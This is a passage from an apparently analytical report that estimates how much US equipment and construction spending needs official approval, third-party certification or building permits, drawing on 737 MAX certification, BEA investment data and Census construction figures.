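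Eight years is unusually long, partly because the pandemic and Boeing's own technical problems slowed the work. The FAA also became much stricter after two crashes of the larger MAX 8 killed 346 people. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) lists changes the agency required, including new flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a redesigned system for keeping ice off the engines. The largest model, the 737-10, made nearly 1,000 test flights before the FAA certified it on 20 October, according to Boeing (2026).

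The new-design share counts only output that depends on decisions like these:

$$N = \frac{\sum_i n_i v_i}{V}$$

Here $n_i$ is the fraction of group $i$ whose design still lacks approval. This would be zero for goods already sold, because the law forbids selling them without approval, so the formula only makes sense for planned output as of a particular date.

On 1 January 2026, for example, neither the MAX 7 nor the 737-10 had a certificate. Boeing delivered 524 jets in the first ten months of the year, none of them either model. The first MAX 7 could reach Southwest Airlines as soon as 14 December (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*), and the first 737-10 will go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*). So almost none of Boeing's 2026 deliveries had been waiting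 for a design approval when the year began.

New designs made up a larger share of the jets Boeing wanted to deliver than of those it did deliver. If it had planned to deliver 650 jets, including 50 of the two new models combined, the new-design share would have been about 8% by number of aircraft. But Catchpole reports that wing production is limiting 737 output, so earlier approval might not have led to more aircraft in total. Boeing might have built 50 fewer jets of the older models instead.

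Some changes to approved designs also need approval. In October Air New Zealand took delivery of two Boeing 787s while European regulators were still deciding whether to certify the sleep pods in economy class. Only the pods still needed approval, so only their value would belong in the new-design share. The MAX 7 has much in common with the MAX 8, but Boeing couldn't deliver it until the FAA had approved the whole design, so its full price belongs in the share.

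### How long an old approval lasts

Under CustomsMobile's *14 CFR 21.51*, a type certificate stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise ends it. An old design may still have to meet newer rules, such as those on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency, before a new copy can get an airworthiness certificate. Carmakers, by contrast, need a new EPA certificate every model year even if they change nothing. Unchanged cars aren't new designs, so it would be sensible to list their renewals separately.

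A company that wants to build new aircraft to an existing type certificate must hold the certificate or have a licence from the holder, and it must also meet the FAA's production rules. Even an AI company with a very good factory would need Boeing's agreement to build 737s.

How much output depends on new design approvals is largely a matter of how often makers change their designs. Suppose each maker in an industry switches to a new design every $T$ years, stops making the old one, and the switches are spread evenly over time. In the coming year, a fraction $1/T$ of makers will switch, on average halfway through the year. If $T$ is at least one year and output is steady, the new-design share for that year is

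$$N = \frac{1}{2T}$$

This is 2.5% with a new design every 20 years and 10% with one every five years. If AI let makers redesign their products every year, it would be 50%, and with monthly redesigns about 96%. The direct share would be 100% in all four cases. In practice, a maker can keep selling the old design while it waits for approval of the new one, so it loses only the improvement during the wait.

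A developer needs a new approval for each site, even when reusing old drawings, so a low new-design share for buildings would be misleading.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Usual total |
|---|---|---|
| How much of what the economy makes or buys needs approval? | Direct share | GDP, fixed investment or energy supplied |
| How much new capital would be unusable if approvals stopped? | Gated share | Fixed investment |
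| How much planned output depends on a design approval still to come? | New-design share | Planned output over the same period |

The gated share matters most for factories and data centres, where cheap buildings hold expensive machines. The new-design share is usually more informative for mass-produced goods with design approvals, such as aircraft and engines. The direct share is the easiest to calculate from published statistics, and it is the starting point for calculating the other two.

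To decide how many staff to hire, an authority needs the number of applications rather than the approved share. A garage and a chip factory may each need one building permit, although the factory costs a hundred thousand times as much.

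## Machinery and equipment

American businesses spent $1,643 billion on equipment in 2025, or 5.3% of GDP, according to BEA (2026). Households spent another $2,264 billion on durable goods such as cars, furniture and phones, or 7.4% of GDP. Together, this spending was equal to about an eighth of GDP, although some of it went on imports. These figures exclude government purchases, which include all military aircraft.

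BEA sorts the business purchases into information processing equipment ($627 billion), transportation equipment ($352 billion), industrial equipment ($341 billion) and everything else ($324 billion). These groups don't match the four classes of approval. For example, medical scanners are grouped with servers, and airliners are grouped with delivery vans. BEA publishes separate figures for some products, such as aircraft, and the estimates below use assumed fractions for the others.

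The 2025 figures predate BEA's September 2026 revision. For example, BEA first estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the last quarter of 2025, but *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives a revised rate of 0.2%. That changes the level of GDP by only about 0.3%, much less than the error in the assumed fractions.

### Aircraft, engines and parts

Businesses spent $72.8 billion on aircraft in 2025, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*. This was 0.24% of GDP and 4.4% of equipment investment. Apart from small drones, practically all of this spending went to aircraft that need official approval.

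The 2025 figure was a record, 52% higher than in 2024, when a strike at Boeing delayed deliveries. The average for the ten years to 2025 was only about $45 billion, so the choice of year matters.

Investment may also fall when an authority withdraws its approval. Aircraft investment fell from $56.0 billion in 2018 to $29.4 billion in 2019, a drop of about 0.1% of GDP. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, and Boeing stopped delivering it. But the grounding can't explain all of the changes, because investment rose to $40.0 billion in 2020 even though the grounding lasted until that November and the pandemic had left airlines with far more aircraft than they needed.

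Investment includes the Airbus jets that American airlines buy but not the Boeing jets that foreign airlines buy. The better measure of American production is the $151.1 billion of value added that AIA attributes directly to commercial aerospace, about 0.5% of GDP. It covers engines and parts as well as finished aircraft. The two figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some output.

The FAA estimates that civil aviation's economic impact was a little over 5% of GDP in the years before the pandemic, about ten times the manufacturers' value added and twenty times what businesses spend on aircraft. Besides manufacturing, the FAA's total includes airlines, airports, air freight, and what visitors who arrive by air spend on hotels, meals and entertainment. Like the Canadian total, it also includes suppliers' output and employees' spending.

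The 5% figure shouldn't be used as the approved share because it includes things like hotel rooms in Orlando, which don't need a type certificate. The hotels depend on approved aircraft to bring guests, but if the FAA stopped approving new aircraft, the existing fleet could keep flying. An airliner lasts about 25 years, so airlines would lose roughly 4% of their capacity in the first year, plus whatever they had hoped to add. The whole 5% would be at risk only if the authorities grounded every aircraft at once, as they did for a few days in September 2001.

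### Medical devices

Spending on medical equipment and instruments was $134.3 billion in 2025, or 0.44% of GDP, according to BEA. It has grown by about 5.5% a year since 2000, much more steadily than spending on aircraft.

This covers equipment that hospitals and doctors use for more than a year, such as scanners and patient monitors. It leaves out implants and disposable items. An implanted heart valve, for example, counts as part of the cost of treatment, not as investment. Total American sales of medical devices, including implants and disposables, are probably around $200 billion a year.

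BEA doesn't divide the spending by regulatory route. According to an FDA breakdown, 47% of device types are low-risk, 43% medium-risk and 10% high-risk. But these percentages are a poor guide to spending, because an MRI scanner and a tongue depressor each count as one type.

Most of the expensive machines in a hospital need FDA clearance, including MRI and CT scanners, ultrasound machines, ventilators and patient monitors. Many simpler items, such as examination tables and hand-held surgical instruments, need no prior check. Full approval applies mainly to implants, which aren't in the investment figure, but some equipment also needs it, such as the defibrillators on airport walls.

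If 80% of the spending goes on devices that need an FDA decision, $107 billion is subject to official approval, nearly all of it through clearance. The other $27 billion needs no prior check. The 80% is a judgement based on what hospitals buy, and anything from 60% to 95% is plausible. The FDA's decision covers a design, so a hospital can buy more scanners of an existing model without waiting for a new one.

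### Phones, network equipment and other electronics

Excluding computers and medical equipment, business spending on information processing equipment is $222 billion. This covers communication equipment, non-medical instruments, copiers and office machines, according to DBnomics' copy of BEA's detailed table, *Table 5.5.5. Private Fixed Investment in Equipment by Type*.

Mobile base stations, Wi-Fi access points and two-way radios are designed to transmit radio signals, so they need third-party certification. Fibre-optic switches, laboratory instruments and copiers mostly don't transmit, and their makers can use a supplier's declaration instead. The accounts don't separate the two classes. Assuming an even split, each accounts for $111 billion.

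Households buy more radio equipment than businesses do, but their purchases are even harder to find in the accounts. BEA includes televisions, tablets and home computers in recreational goods, alongside boats and sports equipment. It puts phones in "other durable goods" with jewellery and spectacles. Spending on the two groups totalled $999 billion in 2025. If a third of that went on devices with certified transmitters, those devices would account for $333 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. This is the weakest estimate in the section, because the true fraction could easily be a fifth or a half.

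Many other machines contain a small radio. A modern tractor may have a mobile data connection, and a warehouse robot usually has Wi-Fi. Machine makers generally buy a radio module that is already certified. Only the module counts towards the direct share, and it may cost $20 in a machine that sells for $200,000. Counting the whole machine would put most new machinery in the third-party class because of a part that rarely causes delays.

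### Cars and trucks

Excluding aircraft, businesses spent $279 billion on transportation equipment in 2025. Heavy trucks, buses and trailers accounted for $64.5 billion, according to BEA. The rest went on light trucks (vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles), cars, ships and trains. Light trucks are by far the largest item, at about $178 billion in 2024. Households spent a further $758 billion on motor vehicles and parts.

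Used vehicles complicate both figures because BEA subtracts the used equipment that businesses sell from their investment. When a rental company sells a two-year-old car to a family, business investment falls and household consumption rises. Adding the two figures mostly cancels this out and gives $1,037 billion. About a fifth of that probably goes on ships, trains, spare parts, tyres and dealers' margins on used cars, which leaves about $830 billion for new road vehicles, or 2.7% of GDP. Sales data give a similar total. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year at an average price of nearly $50,000, which comes to about $800 billion before adding heavy trucks.

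In the United States, manufacturers declare for themselves that these vehicles meet safety standards, so none of the $830 billion counts as approved. Under EU rules, all of it would need official approval, which would add 2.7% of GDP to the approved share. Counting the EPA's emissions certificates as approval has almost the same effect, though it slightly overstates the total because trailers have no engine and the EPA certifies a heavy truck's engine separately from the truck.

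EU rules would also move medical devices from official approval to third-party certification. Most phones would move from third-party certification to self-declaration, because EU law lets makers of radio equipment certify it themselves if they follow the official standards. Official approval would then cover about 3.0% of GDP and third-party certification about 0.4%.

### Servers and chips

Businesses spent $270.8 billion on computers and related equipment in 2025, or 0.9% of GDP, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. Spending was about $100 billion a year in both 1999 and early 2017. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached an annual rate of $406 billion, according to BEA's quarterly figures.

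Part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than extra hardware. Computers had been getting cheaper for decades, but Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

A server's maker can use a supplier's declaration for its radio emissions, without any authority reviewing the design. The chips inside need no prior check for sale in the United States. Exporting the most advanced chips to some countries requires a licence, but the licence restricts who may buy them rather than whether they may be used. The price of a server already includes its chips.

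The AI boom is reducing the approved share of equipment investment because spending on servers is growing faster than spending on approved equipment. Official approval covers about 12% of business equipment at 2025 levels. If spending on computers rises to $406 billion and everything else stays the same, the share falls to 11%. Baker calls recent investment growth "almost entirely an AI story". Equipment investment was 14% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after adjusting for inflation, according to BEA's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*. BEA estimates that investment in transportation equipment fell at an annual rate of 7.9% that quarter, although it had risen at a rate of 24.6% the quarter before.

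### Factory, farm and construction machines

Industrial equipment ($341 billion, or 1.1% of GDP) includes machine tools, conveyor systems, transformers, electric motors, and specialised machines for industries such as food and chipmaking. Hardly any of it needs official approval.

Industrial robots are a small part of this. North American companies have recently ordered about $2 billion of them a year, according to the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. That is less than 0.01% of GDP, though a working robot cell costs several times as much as the robot. Orders for metalworking machine tools are about $5 billion a year. Robots and machine tools matter most to Davidson and Hadshar's feedback loop, in which factories build more factories, but orders are so small that they barely affect today's approved share. That share would fall if the number of these machines grew a hundredfold.

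Some manufacturers have to file reports with a federal agency but don't need its approval to sell, so these cases count as self-declaration. Before selling a laser cutter, its manufacturer sends the FDA a report on the laser's safety features. Manufacturers of electric motors and distribution transformers report to the Department of Energy that each model meets efficiency standards.

The rules are different for boilers and pressure vessels. Most states require an inspector who doesn't work for the manufacturer to check a boiler while it is being built. BEA groups boilers with other items under fabricated metal products. If we assume that 5% of industrial equipment needs such a check, $17 billion of it falls under third-party certification.

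The last of BEA's four groups came to $324 billion in 2025, or 1.1% of GDP. It covers farm, construction and mining machinery, service-industry machines such as commercial refrigerators, some electrical equipment, and furniture. Furniture accounted for $52 billion in 2023, according to DBnomics' copy of the table.

The main items that need approval in this group are diesel engines, which the EPA certifies. If engine-driven machines make up half of the group's value, and the engine accounts for a tenth of each machine's price, the engines are worth about $16 billion. A smaller category is electrical machines used in underground coal mines, which the federal mine safety agency must approve if they could ignite methane.

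### Steel, cement and new materials

American mills sell well over $100 billion of steel a year, and cement producers sell roughly $16 billion of cement, all without needing permission. These sales don't appear separately in the equipment figures because the price of a finished machine already includes its materials.

New chemicals need official approval. A company that wants to make a chemical not on the EPA's national inventory must notify the agency at least 90 days before production and can't start until the agency has decided whether the substance is safe enough. The review often takes longer than 90 days. A new steel alloy usually doesn't need approval, since the law treats it as a mixture of metals already on the inventory, but a new battery electrolyte or plastic may need it.

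This approval has almost no effect on the direct share, because nearly all materials in use today are old. It could matter more if AI systems found useful new substances every week. Each substance would need its own approval, and a factory designed around one couldn't start production until that approval was granted.

### What governs machines that need no approval

Even when machines need no approval, courts, safety agencies, insurers and customers can all make it more expensive to sell bad ones, and some of them can also delay sales of good ones.

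In most American states, someone injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Injured workers usually receive workers' compensation instead of the right to sue their employer, so a machine operator who is hurt has a strong reason to sue the machine's manufacturer. Liability law doesn't require a manufacturer to wait before selling a machine, though a careful company may choose to spend months on extra tests to reduce its risk.

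The risk of lawsuits can still be large enough to stop production. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over light aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. High fuel prices, recessions and a large supply of used aircraft had also hurt sales, so lawsuits probably caused only part of the decline. But FAA approval of these aircraft hadn't protected their makers from being sued.

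#### Recalls and a sudden ban on hoverboards

Regulators can order or negotiate a recall once a product turns out to be dangerous. NHTSA does this for vehicles and the Consumer Product Safety Commission for most household goods. No agency has a similar general power over factory machines. A recall usually comes too late to delay a launch, though dealers must fix the fault in a recalled new car before handing it over.

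Hoverboards needed no approval before sale when they began catching fire in late 2015. Amazon removed many models that December. In February 2016 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told makers and importers that it would consider hoverboards unsafe, and could seize them at the border, unless they met a new UL electrical standard. The first certified models appeared in May. Certification had become close to mandatory in about half a year, without a new law. The same could happen to home robots after a few bad accidents.

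#### Workplace safety rules

OSHA regulates employers, not the companies that make their machines. Employers must, for example, guard moving parts and let workers lock off the power before repairs. OSHA can fine employers who break these rules, but employers don't need its approval before switching on a machine.

An industry standard for robots calls for a risk assessment of each installation, covering the robot, its tools and the people who work near it. The company installing the robot usually does the assessment itself, often while it waits for parts, so the assessment may add a few weeks or no time at all. A factory with no human workers would have little to assess. Most of OSHA's rules would apply there only when people came in for repairs, because the rules protect employees.

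Requiring listed electrical equipment can cause more delay, because a private laboratory has to test each model, which typically takes several weeks to a few months. A laboratory can often send an engineer to examine a machine that is already on site, which is quicker.

#### Insurers and buyers

Insurers' requirements can work almost like government approval of a machine. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring American boilers in 1866, after a series of deadly explosions, and inspected them as a condition of coverage. States didn't start to adopt detailed boiler laws until decades later. Today a property insurer may refuse to cover a factory with untested equipment, or charge it much more. A lender will then often refuse to finance the factory, though a company with enough cash can go ahead without insurance or a loan.

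Buyers' own checks often take the longest. A carmaker normally tests sample parts from a new supplier and signs off on the production process before it accepts regular deliveries. The standard tests for chips used in cars include running them at high temperature for 1,000 hours, which takes six weeks however skilled the test engineers are. A chipmaker may run a new production machine on trial for months, because a small fault can ruin many chips before anyone notices.

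A machine that needs no approval can take longer to reach full use than a phone that needs certification, because the machine's buyer may run its own tests first. But the buyer can change or drop those tests. A company that designs machines for its own factories can install them as soon as it accepts the risk, and it may learn more from using them than from testing them further. It can't do this with an aircraft or a reactor, which needs a regulator's approval before use.

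### Equipment by class

The table shows 2025 spending in each of the four classes, in billions of dollars. It counts vehicles as self-declared and leaves out OSHA's rule on listed electrical equipment. The split between the last two columns is especially rough, but it doesn't affect the approved share.

| Group | Total | Share of GDP | Official approval | Third-party certification | Self-declaration | No prior check |
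|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 73 | 0.2% | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical equipment | 134 | 0.4% | 107 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Communication equipment, instruments, office machines | 222 | 0.7% | 0 | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| Computers | 271 | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 271 | 0 |
| Business vehicles, ships and trains | 279 | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 279 | 0 |
| Industrial equipment | 341 | 1.1% | 0 | 17 | 108 | 216 |
| Farm, construction and other machines, furniture | 324 | 1.1% | 16 | 0 | 62 | 246 |
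| **All business equipment** | **1,643** | **5.3%** | **196** | **128** | **830** | **489** |
| Household vehicles and parts | 758 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 758 | 0 |
| Household furniture and appliances | 507 | 1.6% | 0 | 0 | 101 | 406 |
| Household electronics and other durables | 999 | 3.2% | 0 | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| **Total** | **3,907** | **12.7%** | **196** | **461** | **2,023** | **1,228** |
| **Share of GDP** | **12.7%** | | **0.6%** | **1.5%** | **6.6%** | **4.0%** |

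Rows and columns may not add up exactly because of rounding. Commercial ships need Coast Guard approval, so grouping them with vehicles slightly understates how much equipment needs official approval.

Official approval covers $196 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, and third-party certification covers another 1.5%. The next table shows how much each uncertain assignment would change the approved total.

| Change | Approved spending | As a share of GDP |
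|---|---|---|
| Count new vehicles as officially approved | +$830 billion | +2.7% |
| Count the rule on listed electrical equipment | +$620 billion | +2.0% |
| Certified share of household electronics and other durables is 20% or 50%, not a third | −$133 billion or +$166 billion | −0.4% or +0.5% |
| Certified share of business communication equipment, instruments and office machines is 25% or 75%, not half | −$55 billion or +$55 billion | −0.2% or +0.2% |
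| Share of medical equipment needing an FDA decision is 60% or 95%, not 80% | −$27 billion or +$20 billion | ±0.1% |
| Use average aircraft spending for 2016–2025 | −$28 billion | −0.1% |

The first two changes depend on which rules one counts, so better statistics wouldn't settle whether to make them. Prior approval covers about 17% of spending on equipment and durable goods without either change and 54% with both.

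The $620 billion for listed electrical equipment assumes that the rule applies to all computers, the communication equipment and office machines not already certified, half of the remaining industrial equipment, and a quarter of the remaining farm, construction and other machines. These goods count toward the approved total under the definition of third-party certification. But a listing covers every copy of a model, and nearly all the servers and motors in a catalogue are already listed. The rule would therefore mainly delay new designs, except purpose-built machines that qualify for OSHA's exception. Local electrical codes would still apply in a factory with no employees.

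## Buildings and other structures

Most buildings, unlike most machines, need official approval. Usually a local official must approve them before work starts and again before anyone moves in.

### How a building permit works

American cities, counties and states enforce building codes, which set minimum standards for structural strength, fire safety, wiring, access for disabled people and much else. Most of these codes are locally amended versions of the International Building Code, a model code that a private association updates every three years.

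For a new factory, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The developer sends the local building department drawings and calculations, which a licensed architect or engineer has usually signed.
2. Plan reviewers check them against the code. They often find something to correct, and the developer sends in a revised set.
3. Once the plans comply, the department issues a building permit and work can start.
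4. Inspectors visit before the builder covers things up. They look at the steel in the foundations before the concrete goes in, for example, and at the wiring before the walls close.
5. After a final inspection, the department issues a certificate of occupancy. Nobody may normally use the building without one.

The department generally has to approve plans that comply, so outright refusals are rare. Corrections are common, though, and each round takes time. A small alteration may get its permit the same day, while a large or unusual building can take months. If the developer significantly changes the design during construction, reviewers have to check the plans again, so a builder whose AI kept making significant improvements would face repeated reviews.

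Many departments have ways to shorten the wait. They may let the builder start on the foundations while reviewers check the rest, or issue a temporary certificate for the part of a building that is ready. Some review a housebuilder's standard plans once and then check only how the house fits each plot. This is partway to design approval, but every house still needs its own permit and inspections. Florida lets developers hire private firms to review plans and inspect the work, but the local department still issues the permit, so this remains official approval.

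Zoning is a separate set of local rules about how a plot may be used and how tall and large the structures on it may be. Environmental review is a study of a project's likely effects. An agency must consider this study before it approves certain projects, especially those that need federal money, land or permits.

### Construction spending by type

Construction spending ran at an annual rate of $2,186 billion in September 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026). Private owners accounted for $1,639 billion and governments for $547 billion. The total is 6.6% of GDP, which is about $33 trillion.

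FRED's *Total Construction Spending* (2026) gives a newer total of $2,216 billion for October and lowers the September figure to $2,180 billion. The table uses the first estimates for September, which break the total down by type.

| Type | Billions of dollars a year | Change on a year earlier | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New private homes | 519 | −2% | 1.6% |
| Improvements to private homes | 329 | −18% | 1.0% |
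| Power | 192 | +11% | 0.6% |
| Manufacturing | 170 | −17% | 0.5% |
| Offices, including data centres | 162 | +33% | 0.5% |
| Highways and streets | 151 | +4% | 0.5% |
| Education | 138 | −3% | 0.4% |
| Commercial (shops, warehouses, farm buildings) | 123 | −4% | 0.4% |
| Water supply and sewage | 91 | −1% | 0.3% |
| Health care | 76 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Transportation | 74 | +2% | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 160 | 0% | 0.5% |
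| **Total** | **2,186** | **−3%** | **6.6%** |

The figure for home improvements is total private housing spending minus spending on new homes. It varies a lot, and fell 13% from August to September. Spending over the first nine months of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about $371 billion, so the September figure is probably low.

Data centres are the fastest-growing item. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, puts spending on them at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, 94% more than a year earlier. That is about 0.3% of GDP. Data centres now account for more than two-thirds of private spending on office construction, up from 11% before the pandemic. Spending on ordinary offices was $45.9 billion.

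This growth has lifted private non-residential construction spending, which rose from an annual rate of $749 billion in May to $791 billion in September. Offices, including data centres, accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Spending on factories fell slightly over the same months and was well below its level a year earlier.

Builders can keep working for a while under approvals they already have. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, told Peck that the pipeline of approved projects would sustain the data centre boom for "the next few quarters". Spending in a given month is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to get a permit that month, because the builders may have got theirs a year or more earlier.

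#### Spending and value added

Construction spending covers materials, labour, design, overheads and the contractor's profit. It also includes things that become part of the building, such as lifts, pipes and cooling systems. It leaves out land and production machines, so the figure for a chip factory includes the cleanroom but not the machines that print the chips.

Construction spending includes materials, so it is larger than the construction industry's value added, which is about 4.5% of GDP. The industry's value added, unlike construction spending, includes ordinary repairs.

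Spending is the better match for the equipment figures, which also measure what buyers paid.

### How much construction needs a building permit

No official statistic gives the share of construction spending that needs a building permit. There is good evidence on how many places issue permits for new homes. The estimates below for other construction are judgements based on what building codes usually cover.

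#### New homes

More than 99% of the homes that builders start or complete are in places that issue permits, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Construction, October 2026* (2026). The remaining share is so small that the Bureau will stop estimating it from January 2027.

So 99% is a reasonable estimate of permit coverage for new homes. But some rural places issue only a zoning permit, and others check little beyond flood risk. These permits are still official approval, though they usually take less time than a full review.

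Comparing permits with homes started is a poor way to look for homes built without permission, because builders often start work some time after they receive a permit, and the monthly figure for starts comes from a sample survey with a wide margin of error. In October 2026 builders started homes at an annual rate of 1,309,000 and received permits for homes at an annual rate of 1,295,000. In September the annual rate for permits was about 200,000 higher than the rate for starts.

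Manufactured homes, which arrive from a factory largely complete, have to meet a federal code instead of the local one. An agency accepted by the federal housing department, often a private firm, approves the design and checks the factory's work. The factory can then build copies of the design. A buyer usually still needs a local permit to install the home, but local officials don't review its structure again. American factories ship around 100,000 of these homes a year.

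Many states have similar programmes for factory-made offices, classrooms and other modules, so these buildings don't need a full review at every site. If AI-run factories produced data centres as standard modules, much of the checking could happen once per design. The foundations, power supply and fire access would still need local approval.

#### Home improvements

The model codes exempt painting, tiling, carpets, kitchen cabinets and small sheds, among other things, from permits. Extensions, structural changes and most new wiring or plumbing need a permit. The rules for replacing a roof or windows vary from place to place. If 60% of spending on improvements legally needs a permit, that is $198 billion a year, but the share could plausibly be 40% or 80%.

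Many homeowners don't get the permits they need. In California, for example, contractors appear to get permits for only a minority of the heating and cooling systems they replace. The direct share still includes this work because it covers everything that legally requires approval. An estimate of delay should leave it out, because owners who skip the permit don't wait for it. If half of the work that needs a permit goes ahead without one, only about $99 billion of home improvements waits for approval.

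A company could hardly build a large factory this way. Inspectors would notice it, lenders and insurers would ask for the paperwork, and the electricity company would usually refuse to connect the site until an inspector had approved the wiring.

#### Factories, offices and other private buildings

Private owners spend about $565 billion a year on factories, offices, shops, hotels, hospitals and similar buildings. Nearly all of them need a permit, and 95% seems a fair estimate.

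The main exceptions depend on location. Texas counties have no general power to enforce a building code on a factory outside city limits, although they require permits in flood-prone areas, and some enforce a fire code. The figure of less than 1% for new homes may not hold for factories, which can be built where few people want to live. Building departments may also hardly look at the outdoor pipes and vessels that make up most of a large refinery. Because of these exceptions, the true share could be as low as 85%.

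If building permits became the main obstacle to growth, companies would have a reason to move to places that don't require them. They would still need roads, power and water there, and usually other permits, such as one for air pollution.

#### Farm buildings, wells and mines

Many states exempt barns and other farm buildings from the building code, sometimes only if the public doesn't use them. Farm buildings are a small part of commercial construction, perhaps $10 billion a year. If half of that is exempt, it changes the total by only $5 billion.

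The Census Bureau's construction figures leave out oil and gas wells and mine shafts, but BEA counts them as structures, so comparing the two sources gives a rough estimate of spending on them. FRED's *Private fixed investment in new structures* (2026), which draws on BEA's accounts, shows businesses investing in new structures at an annual rate of $846 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $90 billion more than the Census Bureau's figure for private construction other than housing in May and June, and wells and mines probably account for most of the difference.

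A well's operator normally needs a drilling permit from a state regulator instead of a building permit. Like a building permit, this is official approval for one site, though Texas often grants it within days. On federal land the operator also needs approval from the Bureau of Land Management. Mines need permits too, and those for a large new mine may take years. Including wells and mines would raise the officially approved share of GDP by about 0.3 percentage points.

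#### Highways, other public works and federal land

State and local governments build most roads. A state transportation department designs a highway or hires someone to design it, approves the drawings and inspects the contractor's work. The department owns the road, so it is a customer checking a supplier's work, which doesn't count as prior approval. Highways don't need building permits, though some projects need other permissions, such as a federal permit to fill wetlands.

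Who approves a public building varies. A city building a library usually needs a permit from its own building department, which is at least a different office from the one in charge of the project. In California, a state agency reviews the plans for public schools. The University of California's own building officials approve its buildings. If 80% of spending on public buildings goes to projects that need a permit or an equivalent state approval, that comes to $175 billion.

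Federal agencies don't need local permits for their own buildings. By law they must follow a national model code as far as they can and let local officials see the plans, but those officials can only make recommendations. The federal government pays for very little construction directly, probably around $35 billion a year.

Private companies that build on federal land can avoid some local decisions, but they need permission from the agency that manages the land and often still need a local permit. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for private AI data centres.

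Utilities rarely need a building permit for power lines, substations and similar equipment, because the International Building Code exempts them. An independent company building a solar farm usually does need one. If 30% of power construction needs a building permit, the total is $57 billion, but the 30% is little better than a guess. This figure leaves out the separate licences that many power plants also need.

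The other public works and networks include railways, airports, phone networks, dams, and water and sewage systems. Pipes and tracks mostly don't need a building permit, while terminals and treatment works often do. The 30% here is also a rough assumption.

#### The total

The table brings these estimates together, in billions of dollars a year. Public housing is included with public buildings.

| Type | Spending | Share needing a building permit | Amount | Plausible range |
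|---|---|---|---|---|
| New private homes | 519 | 99% | 514 | 97–100% |
| Improvements to private homes | 329 | 60% | 198 | 40–80% |
| Private buildings other than homes | 565 | 95% | 537 | 85–99% |
| Public buildings | 219 | 80% | 175 | 60–95% |
| Power | 192 | 30% | 57 | 10–60% |
| Highways and streets | 151 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Other public works and networks | 210 | 30% | 63 | 10–50% |
| **Total** | **2,186** | **71%** | **1,545** | **59–81%** |

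About 71% of construction spending therefore needs a building permit, which is 4.7% of GDP. The range in the last row assumes that the estimates are all too high or all too low, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle. Even the low end is 3.9% of GDP, several times the 0.6% for equipment that needs official approval.

Applying the same 71% to the construction industry's value added gives about 3.2% of GDP. Using the nine-month average for home improvements instead of the September figure would add $25 billion to the permit total, or less than 0.1% of GDP.

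Some of the other 29% needs official approval of another kind. Counting all public buildings, power projects, highways and other public works as approved would raise the total to $2,021 billion, or 6.1% of GDP. This is an upper limit, and it is too high because a state can resurface an existing road without asking an outside authority for permission each time. It leaves out only exempt home improvements and a few private buildings.

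### A fifth of investment but half of the capital

Investment in nonresidential structures made up 2.7% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED. That was $879 billion a year, about a fifth of all business investment. Roughly $37 billion of it went to things other than new structures, mainly brokers' commissions and purchases of existing buildings.

In Binder's model of the American economy, structures are about half of the productive capital. The two figures are compatible, for two reasons.

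Business investment includes software and research, while Binder's capital consists of physical things. In 2025, businesses invested $893 billion in structures and $1,643 billion in equipment, going by the average of BEA's quarterly figures. Structures were therefore about 35% of physical investment.

The other reason is that structures last longer. They typically lose 2% to 4% of their value a year in Binder's data, compared with 10% to 20% for equipment. Suppose the rates are 3% and 15%, and spending on both grows by 3% a year. Using the earlier formula for the capital stock, $K = I/(\delta + g)$, the 2025 figures give

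$$\frac{893/0.06}{893/0.06 + 1643/0.18} \approx 62\%$$

This is higher than Binder's half, but the formula assumes decades of steady growth in both kinds of spending, which didn't happen. It still shows how assets that receive a third of physical investment can make up half or more of the stock.

Half of the capital is structures, but probably less than half of it needs building permits. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public infrastructure, such as highways and water systems, to $27 trillion of private capital, because private industry depends on it. This infrastructure mostly doesn't need building permits. If nearly all of it consists of structures, private structures are less than 30% of the total. Some of those are wells, pipelines and power lines, which mostly don't need building permits either.

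#### Which figure to use

Today's construction spending is the right figure for how much current activity has to go through a building department.

A broad industrial boom would probably put more than the current fifth of investment into structures. Firms can now put much of their new equipment into existing buildings, which keeps spending on structures low. Doubling a country's industry with today's methods would take roughly twice as many factories, warehouses and power lines, as well as twice as many machines. The capital stock is therefore a better guide than current investment to what a boom would have to build. In Binder's model, construction and other capital have about equal weight even when the economy grows as fast as it can.

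If the boom were in data centres alone, the direct share of investment needing a permit could stay low for years, even with a very high gated share, because construction is a small part of a data centre's cost. The direct share would rise later if the boom spread to steelworks, chemical plants and robot factories.

If building departments stopped issuing permits, the stoppage would first affect new projects and the machines meant for them. Existing buildings would stay in use, so neither figure measures the immediate loss.

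Cheaper construction could also make the share misleading. Construction productivity has improved little in decades, but if AI and robots halved the cost of a factory building, the building would make up a smaller part of investment even though the factory would still need the same permit.

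## Energy supply

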